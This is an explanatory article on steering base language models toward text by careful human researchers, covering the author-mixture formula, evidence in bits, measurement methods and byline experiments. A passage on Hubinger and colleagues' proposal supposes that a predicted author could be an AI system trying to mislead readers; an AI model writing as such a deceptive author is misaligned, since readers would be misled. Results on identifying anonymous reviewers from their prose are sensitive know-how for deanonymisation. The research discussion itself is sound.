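# Conditioning base language models to write like careful human researchers

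## How a base model infers who is writing

A language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, writes this as p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), the probability of token i given every token before it. To generate text, a computer draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the program again on the longer text.

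Developers first train the model on an enormous collection of documents (books, news articles, code, forum threads), adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit the documents well. A base model has had only this training. To make a post-trained model, developers train it further on example conversations, and usually also to favour the answers that raters preferred, so that it follows instructions and converses. The familiar chatbots run on post-trained models.

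In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of the AI developer Anthropic, describe post-training as selecting and refining one character, the helpful Assistant, from the vast range of characters a base model can write as. The researchers are unsure how complete this account is, but it fits the common experience that a chatbot sounds much the same whatever you ask it.

A base model has no single default voice. It continues a will as a solicitor would and a teenager's diary as a teenager would, because it infers the author from the opening lines. Even the Assistant is one of the characters it can write. Marks and colleagues mention a 2021 project that produced a rudimentary assistant by starting the model off with fourteen sample conversations. The methods described here aim to find opening lines, or labels attached to documents during training, that make a careful human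 researcher the most likely author. Conditioning means fixing such text or labels in advance, so that the model predicts only what would follow them. A cue is any single element that carries evidence about the author, such as a name, a date or a citation style.

### One opening, four authors

An invented document begins, "For six years the town of Hallam put fluoride in its water, and for six years nobody checked whether it did any good." Many people could have written that sentence, and they would continue it differently.

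- A researcher: "We obtained dental records for 4,112 children who started school in those years and compared them with children in two neighbouring towns."
- A journalist: "'I assumed somebody was keeping count,' said Maria Oakes, who sat on the council when it approved the scheme."
- A satirist: "The council has now appointed a panel of teeth to look into it."
- An AI system: "This case highlights the importance of evidence-based policymaking, and several key factors deserve consideration."

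A model that predicts well has to spread its probability over all four continuations, in proportion to how often each kind of writer produces an opening like this one. That is the content of the mixture formula:

p(next | text) = sum over authors of p(next | text, author) × p(author | text)

The first factor, p(next | text, author), is the probability that a given author would write a particular continuation, which depends on the author's habits, knowledge and opinions. The second, p(author | text), is the probability of that author given the text so far. The model's prediction is the product of the two factors, summed over all authors.

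Suppose, using made-up numbers, that after the Hallam sentence the probability of being the author is 20 percent for the researcher, 50 for the journalist, 10 for the satirist and 20 for the AI system. Suppose also that the researcher would open the next sentence with "We" 30 percent of the time, the satirist 2 percent, and the other two 1 percent each. The total probability of "We" is then 6 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2, or about 7 percent. If the computer happens to draw "We", the word becomes part of the text, and the researcher becomes by far the most likely author of what follows.

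Each run therefore tends to settle on one author rather than blend the four styles, and two runs from the same opening can settle on different authors. Andreas likewise notes that the model starts without any particular set of beliefs, and that information about the speaker enters by chance as tokens are sampled. If the model's predictions are good, a prompt that gives the researcher a 20 percent probability will yield a researcher's text in about one run out of five.

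Each "author" term in the sum is shorthand for a writer in a particular situation, because what a person writes depends on the deadline, the editor and the readers. Some of the terms hardly stand for writers at all, since the training documents include text that automated processes produced without any intention.

### Does anything inside the model match the formula?

The formula describes a model's behaviour. It is just the law of total probability applied to documents that have authors, so any predictor that matched its training documents perfectly would satisfy it, whatever its internal workings. Nobody has shown that a large language model literally computes the formula, with a list of authors and a weight for each.

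There is decent evidence that models infer something about the author. Andreas built a toy encyclopedia with three types of contributor. A-types believe one set of propositions, B-types believe another, and the third type believes everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He sampled 10,000 articles of ten propositions, each by a single contributor, and trained a small neural network to predict them without author labels. Of the articles the network then generated, 31 percent fitted an A-type author, 33 percent a B-type, and 36 percent only the contradictory type. A simple linear classifier (a "probe") that read the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author of new articles 98 percent of the time. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89 percent of the time. The network as a whole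 has no single set of beliefs about the toy world and represents only the beliefs of individual authors.

Chess offers a less artificial case. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes a model trained only to predict the next character in records of games. A probe on the model's internal state distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 much more accurately than the same probe on an untrained network. The model learned to estimate skill because skill helps predict the next move.

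*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) presents the theory closest to the mixture formula. Its first equation is the same formula with "concept" in place of "author". Xie and colleagues prove that the weight concentrates on the right concept as a prompt accumulates examples, assuming that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that the documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, a simple kind of random process. The proof also requires that the right concept be among those that generated the training documents, and that each example carry more information about the concept than the prompt's unnatural format destroys. Applied to authors, this suggests that no prompt can make a model write like a kind of author missing from the training documents, and that a prompt in a format no real document has loses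 some of its evidence about the author. This application is only an analogy, because real prose does not come from hidden Markov models.

Experiments on whether neural networks do this arithmetic internally have so far given clean results mainly at small scale. In *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) found approximations of the correct probabilities inside transformers (the type of network used in current language models) with 4,051 parameters, trained on artificial sequences. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) also reports a near-exact match on synthetic tasks, with errors that grow as sequences exceed the training length.

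Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) present evidence against the Bayesian view of large models in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They tested a property that any Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the data carries no information. If the predictor draws a sample from its own predictions and adds it to the data, its next predictions must stay the same on average, because the sample adds no new information. The models violated this property, and Falck and colleagues conclude that the Bayesian hypothesis is false. They tested prompts made of data points, not essays. But if the same drift occurs in prose, the mix of authors a model infers could shift over a long continuation without any new outside evidence, so a prompt that starts well would not guarantee good writing ten pages later.

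A model may also hold information about the author that it does not report when asked. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gave six base models German texts and asked whether a person or an AI system had written each. Probes on the models' internal states separated the two classes well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked human texts as more likely to be AI-written than AI texts. Simple counts of word sequences also separated the classes, so a successful probe is weak evidence that the model uses the distinction when it predicts text. When the prompt stated what share of the texts came from AI systems, the models' answers shifted less than correct arithmetic requires. Asking a base model who wrote a text is thus a poor way to measure p(author | text), and telling it who the author is may have less effect than one would expect.

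*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, a post-trained model, named the right reviewer for 55 percent of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The model saw one review at a time, with no web access or list of candidates, and the reviews had never been public. Success depended heavily on exposure to the person's writing. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified the writer of under 2 percent of texts by people it rated as wholly unfamiliar. The best models also recognised AI-written text about as well as purpose-built detectors. These results show how much evidence about its writer a page of prose can contain, though not that a base model uses that evidence when it continues a text. A prompt drafted with a chatbot's help probably contains strong evidence of an AI author, whoever is named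 as its author.

### The proposal to predict people

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) gave the fullest early treatment of deliberately using a model's inferences about who is writing, in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They consider how a developer could safely get useful work from a powerful model that only predicts. They propose conditioning it to predict the most useful things that humans would write, with AI safety research as the running example.

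Hubinger and colleagues would avoid asking a base model to predict AI systems, which rules out the usual format where the text to be completed follows the label "AI:". A predictor need not have aims of its own, but if the most likely author of the next page is an AI system that is trying to mislead its readers, an accurate prediction of that page will be misleading. They compare the model to a person doing his best to imitate a malign superintelligence, and nobody should take that person's advice even though he is only human.

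Hubinger and colleagues gave a 2022 OpenAI model the title "The future of AI", and it produced a bland article that ended by crediting "an AI writer". When they put the byline before the article, the model filled in "Sophia". Perhaps the article's blandness was evidence that an AI wrote it, or perhaps bylines at the end of a page are more common on machine-written text. The model was also post-trained, which might have biased it towards describing itself as an AI, so the example is suggestive at most. Hubinger and colleagues expect models to attribute text to AI authors more often as AI text makes up more of the training data, and they expect this to become dangerous when a prompt asks for work beyond human ability.

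They call what the model learns to predict the "camera", a term from earlier work on a predictor that forecasts the footage of a security camera pointed at a diamond. If a thief puts a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the footage looks fine and the forecast is correct, but the diamond is gone. For a language model, the camera is the whole data-collection process: people write things, some of it reaches the internet, a program gathers part of that, and filters discard much of the result. The model predicts the text that remains.

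A base model learns to predict only the text that is collected as training data, which has two consequences for anyone writing a prompt. First, authors whose work is never collected are hard to imitate, and much careful research stays in notebooks, internal memos and conversations. Second, a prompt can condition the model on a report that is presented as true, but not on the report being true, because false reports are presented as true as well.

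The proposal assumes that the model is a pure predictor, which Hubinger and colleagues do not claim to have established. They list other possibilities, from a loose collection of heuristics to an agent that only pretends to predict.

### Human, careful and sincere

The description "a careful human researcher reporting what he or she believes" combines three properties, and a cue can establish one without establishing the others.

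The first is that the author is human. Desai and colleagues separate who wrote the words from who had the ideas, and a person can write up a chatbot's ideas in his own prose. A date well before language models existed is strong evidence that both the words and the ideas came from a human, but it doesn't exclude cranks and hoaxers, who were writing long before then.

The second property is care, meaning that the author checks claims and keeps findings apart from guesses. Andreas discusses TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, models answered truthfully about 38 percent of the time. Large models did worse than small ones, as one would expect if better predictors are also better at predicting popular mistakes. Most of those who repeat an urban legend are sincere humans who haven't checked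 it. When the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had deliberated carefully, the figure rose to 58 percent, and with a prompt full of conspiracy theories it fell below 20 percent. Cues about the author therefore change the content of the answers, but 42 percent were still wrong under the better prompt, and a chatbot could have written the Professor Smith preface as easily as a person could.

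Sincerity is the hardest trait to condition for, because its outward signs are easy to copy. An intelligent lobbyist may check every figure for a white paper and then leave out the ones that hurt the client. Footnotes, confidence intervals and a limitations section are much stronger evidence that an author was careful than that the author believes the conclusion.

Six methods affect these properties. An author's or venue's name at the start of a prompt steers the model toward that person's habits or that journal's standards. Source labels, such as each document's web address, teach the model during training which texts come from where, so that the developer can later prompt for text from a chosen source. Date stamps favour people who were writing in the stated year. Document framing surrounds the text with signs of genuine research to make fiction and parody less likely. Observation-style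 prompts look like part of an existing document, whereas instruction-style prompts tell the model what to write, which few real documents do to their own authors. Training only on text from before a cutoff date removes later writers, including AI systems, from the possible authors, provided the cutoff holds.

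## Choosing the target author and measuring how far a prompt narrows the set

All six methods try to make one kind of author more likely than everyone else who could have written the same opening. The first step is therefore to describe that author in writing, precisely enough that two people reading the same page would usually agree on whether the description fits. For example, the description could be "an epidemiologist who analysed school dental records herself, believes her conclusion and states how sure she is". "A high-quality source" is too broad because it also fits a well-edited marketing page.

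Next comes a list of rivals, the other kinds of author who could plausibly have written the opening. Five of them come up for almost any research topic:

- The careless human believes what he writes but hasn't checked it.
- The satirist borrows the solemn tone of research for a joke.
- The marketer reports only what helps sales.
- The imitator produces the form of a study without having done one. Novelists do this, and so do companies that sell fake papers.
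- The AI system writes fluent prose on any subject, often with no study behind it.

Hubinger and colleagues point to a less obvious imitator, the person who writes prompts for language models. Training documents very likely include some of these prompts. If an opening is improbable enough as a real document, an accurate predictor may treat it as a prompt and continue it with more prompt text.

Few cues make all the other kinds of author less likely. A dull title, for example, makes a satirist less likely but not an AI system. After listing these other kinds of author, the prompt writer estimates how common each one is, then adds cues one at a time and measures how far each addition narrows the set. Testing only the finished prompt would show whether it works, but not which cues to keep.

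### Estimating the base rates

An author's base rate is their share of the training documents on the topic, before any cue. Few developers publish their training documents, but open collections give a rough idea. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned web collection of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats, one of which is academic writing, and released the labelled collection. Topic and format were nearly independent, with a normalised mutual information of about 0.10, where 0 means that the topic gives no information about the format. The overall share of academic writing is therefore a fair first guess for its share within most single topics, though some topics and formats, such as software and documentation, tend to occur together.

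Documents in academic format can lack care or sincerity, so somebody still has to read a sample and count the target authors. Developers also filter the documents they collect, which changes the shares. Wettig and colleagues describe a widely used filter that favours text resembling a reference collection of mostly GPT-4 conversations. This presumably raises the share of chatbot-like text. The share written by AI systems also depends heavily on the years the documents come from.

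A rough estimate of the base rate is good enough, because an error of a factor of two changes the odds by about a factor of two, and a single strong cue changes them far more.

### What a cue is worth

As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 training documents are about fluoride in drinking water and target authors wrote 20 of them. The target share is 2 percent, and the odds that a target author wrote a document picked at random from this set are 20 to 980.

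A cue's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it appears in texts by target authors than in texts by everyone else. If 60 percent of target authors mention an ethics committee's approval on their first page and 2 percent of the others do, the ratio is 30. Multiplying the starting odds of 20 to 980 by 30 gives 600 to 980, which raises the target share to 600/1,580, or 38 percent. Counting documents gives the same answer, since the cue appears in 12 of the 20 target documents and about 20 of the other 980.

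A second cue is a confidence interval, which 50 percent of target authors and 5 percent of other authors report early on. Its likelihood ratio is 10, which would bring the odds to 6,000 to 980 and the target share to 86 percent. This multiplication is valid only if the two cues are independent within each group, meaning that documents with the ethics line are no more likely to contain a confidence interval than other documents by the same kind of author. In practice, writers who include one usually include the other, because both belong to the style of a journal article. For example, among documents with the ethics line, 80 percent of those by target authors might contain a confidence interval, compared with 40 percent of the rest. The second cue would then have a ratio of only 2, bringing the odds to 1,200 to 980 and the target share to 55 percent.

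With logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition:

log₂(odds after the cue) = log₂(odds before the cue) + log₂(likelihood ratio)

Evidence is measured in bits, and each bit doubles the odds. The example starts at −5.6 bits, where 0 would mean even odds. The ethics line adds 4.9 bits, bringing the total to −0.7. The confidence interval would add 3.3 bits if it were independent of the ethics line, but it adds only 1, for a final total of 0.3. Reaching a target share of 95 percent would take 9.9 bits from the starting point, or about two independent cues as strong as the ethics line. A third or fourth sign of journal style won't add enough bits, so it is better to look for a different kind of cue that the remaining rivals would be unlikely to produce.

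Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether a model adds up evidence like this by fitting the same log-odds formula to the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model. They showed it up to 128 example answers in the voice of a persona it normally avoids, such as a psychopath, and measured the probability that its next answer would match the persona. This probability stayed low at first, then climbed steeply and levelled off, as the formula predicts. On conditions left out of the fitting, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98. But the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples, with N examples counting as N^(1−α) for some α between 0 and 1. If α were 0.5, sixteen examples would count as four. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) uses a similar discount and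 attributes it to correlation between the observations.

Laubrock's prompts that stated the share of AI-written texts provide a less direct test for base models. Raising that share from 20 to 80 percent should add 4 bits to the log-odds of the answer "AI". The six base models added between 0.3 and 2 bits, while five of the six post-trained versions added more than 4, up to about 16 bits. The base models' answers also varied little from text to text, so part of the shortfall may come from their log-odds being on a smaller scale overall. Still, a real base model may fall short of a calculated target share, which is what a perfect predictor would reach.

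### Narrowness and target share

A prompt can narrow the set of authors a great deal and still leave the wrong one. The effective number of authors, 2^H, measures only how narrow the set is. Here H = −Σ p log₂ p is the entropy of the set, and p is the probability of each kind of author. The effective number is 6 if six kinds are equally likely and 1 if a single kind is certain.

The fluoride example, with invented percentages for the rivals, looks like this:

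| Kind of author | No cue | Ethics line | Ethics line and confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target author | 2 | 38 | 55 |
| Careless human | 43 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Marketer | 30 | 3 | 0.5 |
| AI system | 20 | 28.5 | 23 |
| Imitator | 3 | 19 | 17 |
| Satirist | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Effective number of authors | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

The ethics line multiplies the target share by 19 and makes the set slightly wider. Most of the probability was on careless humans and marketers before the cue, and afterwards it was spread over target authors, AI systems and imitators. The table shows that nearly all the remaining rivals are AI systems and imitators, so the next cue has to distinguish target authors from those two groups, and another cue against marketers would help little.

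Suppose two prompts each put 90 percent on one kind of author and 2 percent on each of the other five, but one favours the target and the other favours the imitator. Both have an effective number of 1.6, yet the target's share is 90 percent under the first and 2 percent under the second. Low variety among a prompt's outputs therefore doesn't show that the prompt works. The effective number also depends on how finely you divide the list, since splitting careless humans into journalists and bloggers raises it without any change to the prompt. It is therefore useful for little beyond comparing prompts against the same list.

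### Asking the model who wrote it

The quickest of the four measurements is an author probe. You add "This article was written by" to the end of the text and read the model's probabilities for the next words. But the added words are also a cue about the author, and few careful researchers end an article with them.

This is one difficulty with the transcript from Hubinger and colleagues, in which text-davinci-002 gave the author as "an AI writer" when the byline came at the end of its article on the future of AI, and as "Sophia" when the byline came first. They ran the model at temperature zero, so it always took the most probable token. The transcript therefore shows the top answer but not its probability, and "an" could have been the most probable token with only 15 percent. They took the result to suggest that most of the probability lay on an AI author, which a single top answer can't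 establish.

Post-training may also have biased the answer, so a base model's answer would be better evidence of what pretraining alone produces. Hubinger and colleagues tried some of their other prompts on a base model, davinci, but at temperature zero it tended to repeat itself and recite memorised passages. No one can now repeat the original test with confidence, because text-davinci-002 later gave them different outputs at the same setting, presumably because OpenAI had changed something. A better test would also put the byline at the start and end of articles by known human authors. If "an AI writer" also appeared at the end of those articles, the byline's position would explain the result.

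The 2023 paper ended with a list of open problems, and researchers have since run some of the experiments on base models, including tests of how well they can tell human from AI text. In Laubrock's tests of base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, accuracy ranged from fairly good to worse than guessing. Given one human and one AI summary of a textbook chapter, Gemma 3 12B rated the AI text as more AI-like about 88 percent of the time. For short chat messages, Qwen3 8B was right only about 32 percent of the time. The results also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. OLMo 2 answered "AI" for 89 percent of the chat messages when the two options were in one order and for none when the order was reversed.

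Two papers tested whether models can recognize text they wrote themselves. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that the base Llama3-8b scored between 48.5 and 50.3 percent on four sets of texts, where guessing gives 50. The post-trained version beat chance on three of the four. *Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested rarely answered yes when asked whether they had written a text, and that they did little better than chance at picking which of ten models had written it.

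There still appears to be no published version of the experiment closest to the transcript, either on how different openings change the probability a base model gives to "This was written by an AI" or on whether base models attribute expert work to AI systems more often than they do amateur work.

An author probe is therefore more useful for comparing prompts than for estimating the target share. Asking the same question in several wordings, with the options in both orders, can show whether a new cue moves the answer in the right direction. Putting labelled examples before the question may help. In Laubrock's tests, sixteen examples reliably improved the answers in 8 of 11 cases with chat messages, while two examples made hardly any difference.

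You can also ask the model about the author after every sentence of the prompt. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) stopped a story after each sentence, asked the model to rate how happy or sad the story was from 0 to 10, and averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. They note that evidence accumulates at very different rates depending on the text. Asking about the author in the same way would show which sentences of a prompt change the answer.

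Two alternatives don't rely on the byline. Anyone with access to a model's internal states can train a classifier on them, as Laubrock did. But for the Gemma and Qwen models, a classifier trained on newspaper articles ranked chat messages the wrong way round, so the training examples should resemble the documents the prompt is meant to produce. Only developers can implement the second alternative. Hubinger and colleagues suggest inserting tags with each document's web address and date at random points during training. A user could then open such a tag anywhere in a text and see which source the model predicts.

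### Labelling samples without knowing the prompt

Blind labelling takes longer, but it measures the text that the prompt produces. You generate 200 continuations in separate runs at temperature one, where tokens are drawn according to the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most common continuations, which distorts the mix of authors. Then you remove the prompt, shuffle in some real documents, and ask labellers which kind of author each text reads like. If they could see the prompt, they might label its cues instead of the text.

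If the labellers judge 150 of the 200 samples to be on target, the estimated target share is 75 percent. The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or about 6 points. Halving it takes four times as many samples. Comparing two prompts with the same precision also takes more samples, because both estimates are uncertain. If a second prompt scores 68 percent on 200 samples, the difference of 7 points has a margin of about 9 points, which is too wide to conclude that either prompt is better.

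That margin covers only sampling error. It ignores labellers' mistakes, which the hidden real documents help to estimate. Suppose the labellers accept 90 percent of the real documents by target authors but also 20 percent of those by rivals. An observed rate of 75 percent then corresponds to a corrected rate of (75 − 20)/(90 − 20), or about 79 percent, and the margin grows to almost 9 points.

Strong chatbots could do the labelling cheaply, since Desai and colleagues found them about as good as dedicated detectors at telling human from AI text. But because a language model wrote every sample in this test, a good detector might mark them all as AI-written, even those that imitate a careful researcher well. The chatbot must therefore be asked which kind of author the text resembles. Removing dates from the samples is also wise, since Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human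 because it contained a date from before language models existed. When it argued this about AI-written texts based on a person's ideas, its accuracy in judging who wrote the prose fell from 80 to 35 percent.

### Removing one cue at a time

Once a prompt works, you can find out which of its cues are responsible by removing them one at a time. For each cue, you generate and label a new set of samples without it, then put it back before removing the next. Where possible, it is better to replace the cue with something neutral, such as an ordinary sentence on the same topic, because a gap could make the document look odd, which would also change the set of authors.

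The value of a cue depends on the other cues in the prompt. In the fluoride example, removing the confidence interval lowers the target share from 55 to 38 percent, while removing the ethics line instead lowers it to 17 percent. The confidence interval adds 1 bit when the ethics line is present and 3.3 bits when it is absent. The ethics line adds 2.6 bits when the confidence interval is present and 4.9 bits when it is absent.

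Removing cues only one at a time can be misleading. If two cues carry almost the same information, removing either one changes nothing, so someone might wrongly conclude that both are useless and delete them together. Cues that seem to have no effect should therefore also be tested in pairs. With 200 samples per version, effects smaller than about 9 points will mostly be indistinguishable from noise, so this method can find the strong cues but can't rank the weak ones.

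### Scoring real documents by target authors

The last measurement needs neither generated text nor labellers. You collect real documents by target authors and compute how much more probable each one becomes after the prompt than after a neutral opening:

gain = log₂ [ p(document | prompt) / p(document | neutral opening) ]

If only a target author would plausibly have written a document, the mixture formula implies that the document's probability rises in proportion to the target share. Raising that share from 2 to 38 percent multiplies the probability by 19, a gain of 4.2 bits. This is the total gain for a document of any length, because after a few paragraphs the text itself has made the author clear and the prompt adds little. Averaged over 2,000 tokens, the gain would be about 0.002 bits per token, which is easy to miss. It makes more sense to compare the two openings on the same documents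 and score only the first hundred tokens or so.

A gain far above the expected figure means that the prompt reveals something besides the kind of author, most likely the subject. To detect this, one can also score documents written by each rival kind of author separately. In the example, adding the ethics line should make documents by careless humans lose about 2.2 bits and those by marketers 3.3, while those by AI systems should gain 0.5 and those by imitators 2.7. If marketers' pages gain as much as researchers' papers, the prompt has conveyed the topic but not the kind of author.

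The documents must be new to the model, because memorised text is already highly probable after its first few words, which leaves the prompt little room to improve the prediction. Such documents are hard to find, since older work is probably in the training data and anything published after training ended may be partly AI-written. Laubrock instead used articles by a local journalist that, as far as he knew, had never been available in digital form, and messages that students wrote for the study.

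### Checking the facts separately

All four measurements concern who seems to be writing, not whether the text is true. A base model that imitates the Hallam researcher perfectly will report on the dental records of 4,112 children, but it will have invented those records by predicting what such a study would look like. The invented data will also become more convincing as the imitation improves.

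Asking the same model whether its claims are true is a poor substitute for checking them. Laubrock tested simple negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, yet several base models answered poorly when asked directly. Someone has to draw a random sample of claims from the generated texts and look each one up in an outside source, counting any claim to have collected new data as false. They then have to report the share of true claims separately, with its own margin of error.

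## Naming an author or a venue in the prompt

In an ordinary base model, trained on documents without source labels, a person's name at the top of a prompt affects the output only through the training documents that contained it. The person wrote some of these, but others are news stories about her, papers that cite her, interviews, forum arguments and jokes at her expense. The name makes all of these kinds of text more likely, so a prompt meant to produce her own writing needs other details that distinguish it from the rest.

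The effect of naming an author depends heavily on where the name appears in the prompt. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a well-known epidemiologist's name appears on the first page of 1,000 training documents. She wrote 60 of them, 900 mention or quote her, and 40 are imitations, such as parodies and fake endorsements. If the prompt merely mentions her, 6 percent of the matching documents are hers. But suppose her name stands alone on the line under the title in 55 of her own documents, 10 of the documents about her and 15 of the imitations. If the prompt puts her name there, 55 of the 80 matching documents, or 69 percent, are hers. Most of the others are imitations, because imitators copy the byline too.

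Naming an author in the prompt relies on the training documents still having their bylines. Programs that extract articles from web pages can discard the author's name along with the menus and advertisements. Labeling each document with its web address during training avoids this problem, but most base models weren't trained this way.

### Famous names, obscure names, institutions and journals

An author who has published a great deal but whom few people discuss, such as a statistician with 300 long technical posts and no television appearances, is a better choice than a famous one. Famous names appear often in training text, but mostly because other people write about them.

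An obscure or invented name carries almost no information about a particular person. It does no harm, since most research papers have little-known authors, and the form of the byline (initials, a department, a correspondence address) is still some evidence that a researcher wrote the text. But the prompt writer should not let a chatbot invent the name, because the name may mark the text as AI-written. When Desai and colleagues asked models to explain how they recognised the source of AI-written texts, two listed common default names for invented people as a mark of Google's Gemini.

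The most direct test of a byline used computer code. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied an early version of GitHub Copilot, which continued a programmer's file much as a base model continues a document. They gave it an unfinished Python program that was easy to complete with a well-known security flaw, SQL injection, and counted how many of its suggestions had the flaw.

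| Change to the file | Flawed suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Author: Andrey Petrov, who leads a very popular Python library | 4 of 25 |
| Author: Hammond Pearce, who led the study | 11 of 24 |
| One comment reworded | 10 of 25 |
| Tabs in place of spaces | 9 of 25 |
| Misspelled words throughout | 13 of 23 |
| A safe database function added above | 0 of 18 |
| A flawed database function added above | 17 of 18 |

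Flaws dropped from 6 to 4 under the famous name, as Pearce and colleagues had predicted, but that difference is well within chance. Flaws rose under Pearce's name, but hardly more than they did after a comment was reworded. A few lines of neighbouring code, by contrast, almost completely determined whether the generated code was flawed. If prose behaves the same way, a careful first paragraph will improve the output more than a famous author's name.

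An institution's name covers many authors who share editors and habits. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The alignment problem is how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. The resulting essay opened with "Unfortunately, there is no single solution to the AI alignment problem" and went on to describe the steps a solution would involve. That is a sensible prediction, because an article with such a title probably wouldn't contain a solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, an alignment research organisation, the model wrote "This report presents a full solution to the AI alignment problem" and outlined what the report would cover.

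Hubinger and colleagues used their first attempt for both samples, so they did not cherry-pick the pair. But the model was post-trained and ran at temperature zero, so the pair has the same weaknesses as their byline transcript. They add that a report claiming to solve the problem need not contain even the model's best attempt at a solution. The printed sample contains a promise of "a set of principles and strategies" but no actual principles or strategies.

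The added words also introduced both an institution, "ARC", and a genre, "Technical Report", whose introductions routinely include a statement of what the report presents. Running the same title with "Technical Report" alone, and again with an invented institute in place of ARC, would show whether ARC's name had any effect.

A journal's name is associated with even more text than an author's, since thousands of authors have written to the same house rules. A model can therefore learn the journal's form without learning about any of its authors. But journal names appear mostly in reference lists, including those of student essays and health blogs, so "The Lancet" in a prompt may only signal a text that cites *The Lancet*. A full article header with the volume, page range and authors' affiliations is rarer outside real journals, although fake journals copy that too. A medical journal's name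 also reveals the topic, which would inflate the scores of real documents. No one seems to have published a test of journal names in prompts for base models.

### Knowing about a writer and knowing how she writes

A byline can help only if the model has learned how the person writes. Desai and colleagues provide the best evidence on when this happens, though they studied the reverse task of identifying who wrote a text. The unpublished conference reviews described earlier, whose authors the model couldn't have memorised, came from 3,342 people. One member of the team, a former chair of the conference, ran every query himself to keep the reviews private. Claude Fable 5.2's success rate was 55 percent, or 50 percent under a stricter rule for matching names.

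Desai and colleagues also gave Fable 5.2 each reviewer's name alone and asked it to rate how familiar the name was, from 0 to 3. The model identified the writer of 76 percent of reviews by people it rated 3, and of none by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it identified the writer of 2 percent of comments by users who had not been active in that forum over the previous year, and 69 percent of comments by users with more than 500 posts there.

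A smaller experiment comes closer to testing whether a byline can make a model write in a particular author's style. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit accounts and the forum each one used, and asked for two comments in the style of each account. They then asked the same model who had written each imitation.

| Accounts | Number | Recognised from at least one imitation |
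|---|---|---|
| Rated familiar, and identified from real comments | 166 | 74 (45%) |
| Rated familiar, but not identified from real comments | 219 | 9 (4%) |
| Not rated familiar, but identified from real comments | 31 | 5 (16%) |
| Neither | 149 | 0 |

The difference between 45 and 4 percent matters most for choosing a byline. The model rated the names in both groups as familiar, but familiarity helped little with imitation unless the model could also recognise the person's writing. A familiarity rating is therefore a poor test of whether a model can write like someone. A better test is to show the model a few pages the person wrote after its training ended and see whether it names the writer.

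The 45 percent may be too high, because the same model wrote and judged the imitations. It could have responded to a pet subject or a catchphrase that wouldn't convince a human reader. On the other hand, the imitations were short comments, and longer ones would have given the judge more evidence.

A name in the prompt can probably make a model write like a particular author only if the model knows that author's writing well. Otherwise, the byline is probably just an ordinary sign of academic format. This is an inference for base models, because Desai and colleagues questioned post-trained models directly, and a base model might have the same knowledge without using it when it continues a page. Laubrock found such a gap between knowledge and use when he asked base models whether a text was human or AI-written.

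Anyone with access to a base model's probabilities could test this by swapping bylines. You take two researchers, A and B, who work on the same topic, and an unpublished text by each. Then you score both texts under both names:

S = log₂ [ p(A's text | A's name) / p(A's text | B's name) ] + log₂ [ p(B's text | B's name) / p(B's text | A's name) ]

If A's name makes all academic prose more probable, it raises both texts equally, and the effect cancels. The sum S is clearly positive only if each name raises the probability of its owner's text more than that of the other's. Averaging S over several dozen pairs would show whether bylines have any effect specific to the person named, and repeating the test with less prominent researchers would show how quickly that effect fades.

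### When the opening contradicts the byline

Desai and colleagues' results also have a drawback for prompting. If a page of prose can identify its writer, an opening you write under somebody else's name contains evidence against the byline. Suppose the byline alone gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the named author. If the 300 words below it are ten times as probable from the other possible authors as from her, the odds fall to 0.4 to 1, and her probability drops from 80 to 29 percent.

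It matters whether a named author fits the paper's subject as well as its style. For each of 34 recent papers on language processing, Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 five keywords and asked it to name two researchers who worked on the problem. It named one of the paper's authors in 12 percent of cases, and in 53 percent when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, the model named an author in 76 percent. A title and abstract point to particular people, so a byline from outside that group is hard to reconcile with them. An economist's name on a paper about tooth enamel may suggest that the paper is a parody or that the author is someone else with the same name.

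Having a chatbot polish the opening makes matters worse, because it removes some of the author's style and adds signs of an AI author. When Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite private reviews to hide their authors' style, the share that two models could attribute fell from about 41 percent to about 15 percent. Ordinary polishing isn't meant to hide the author, so it probably removes less.

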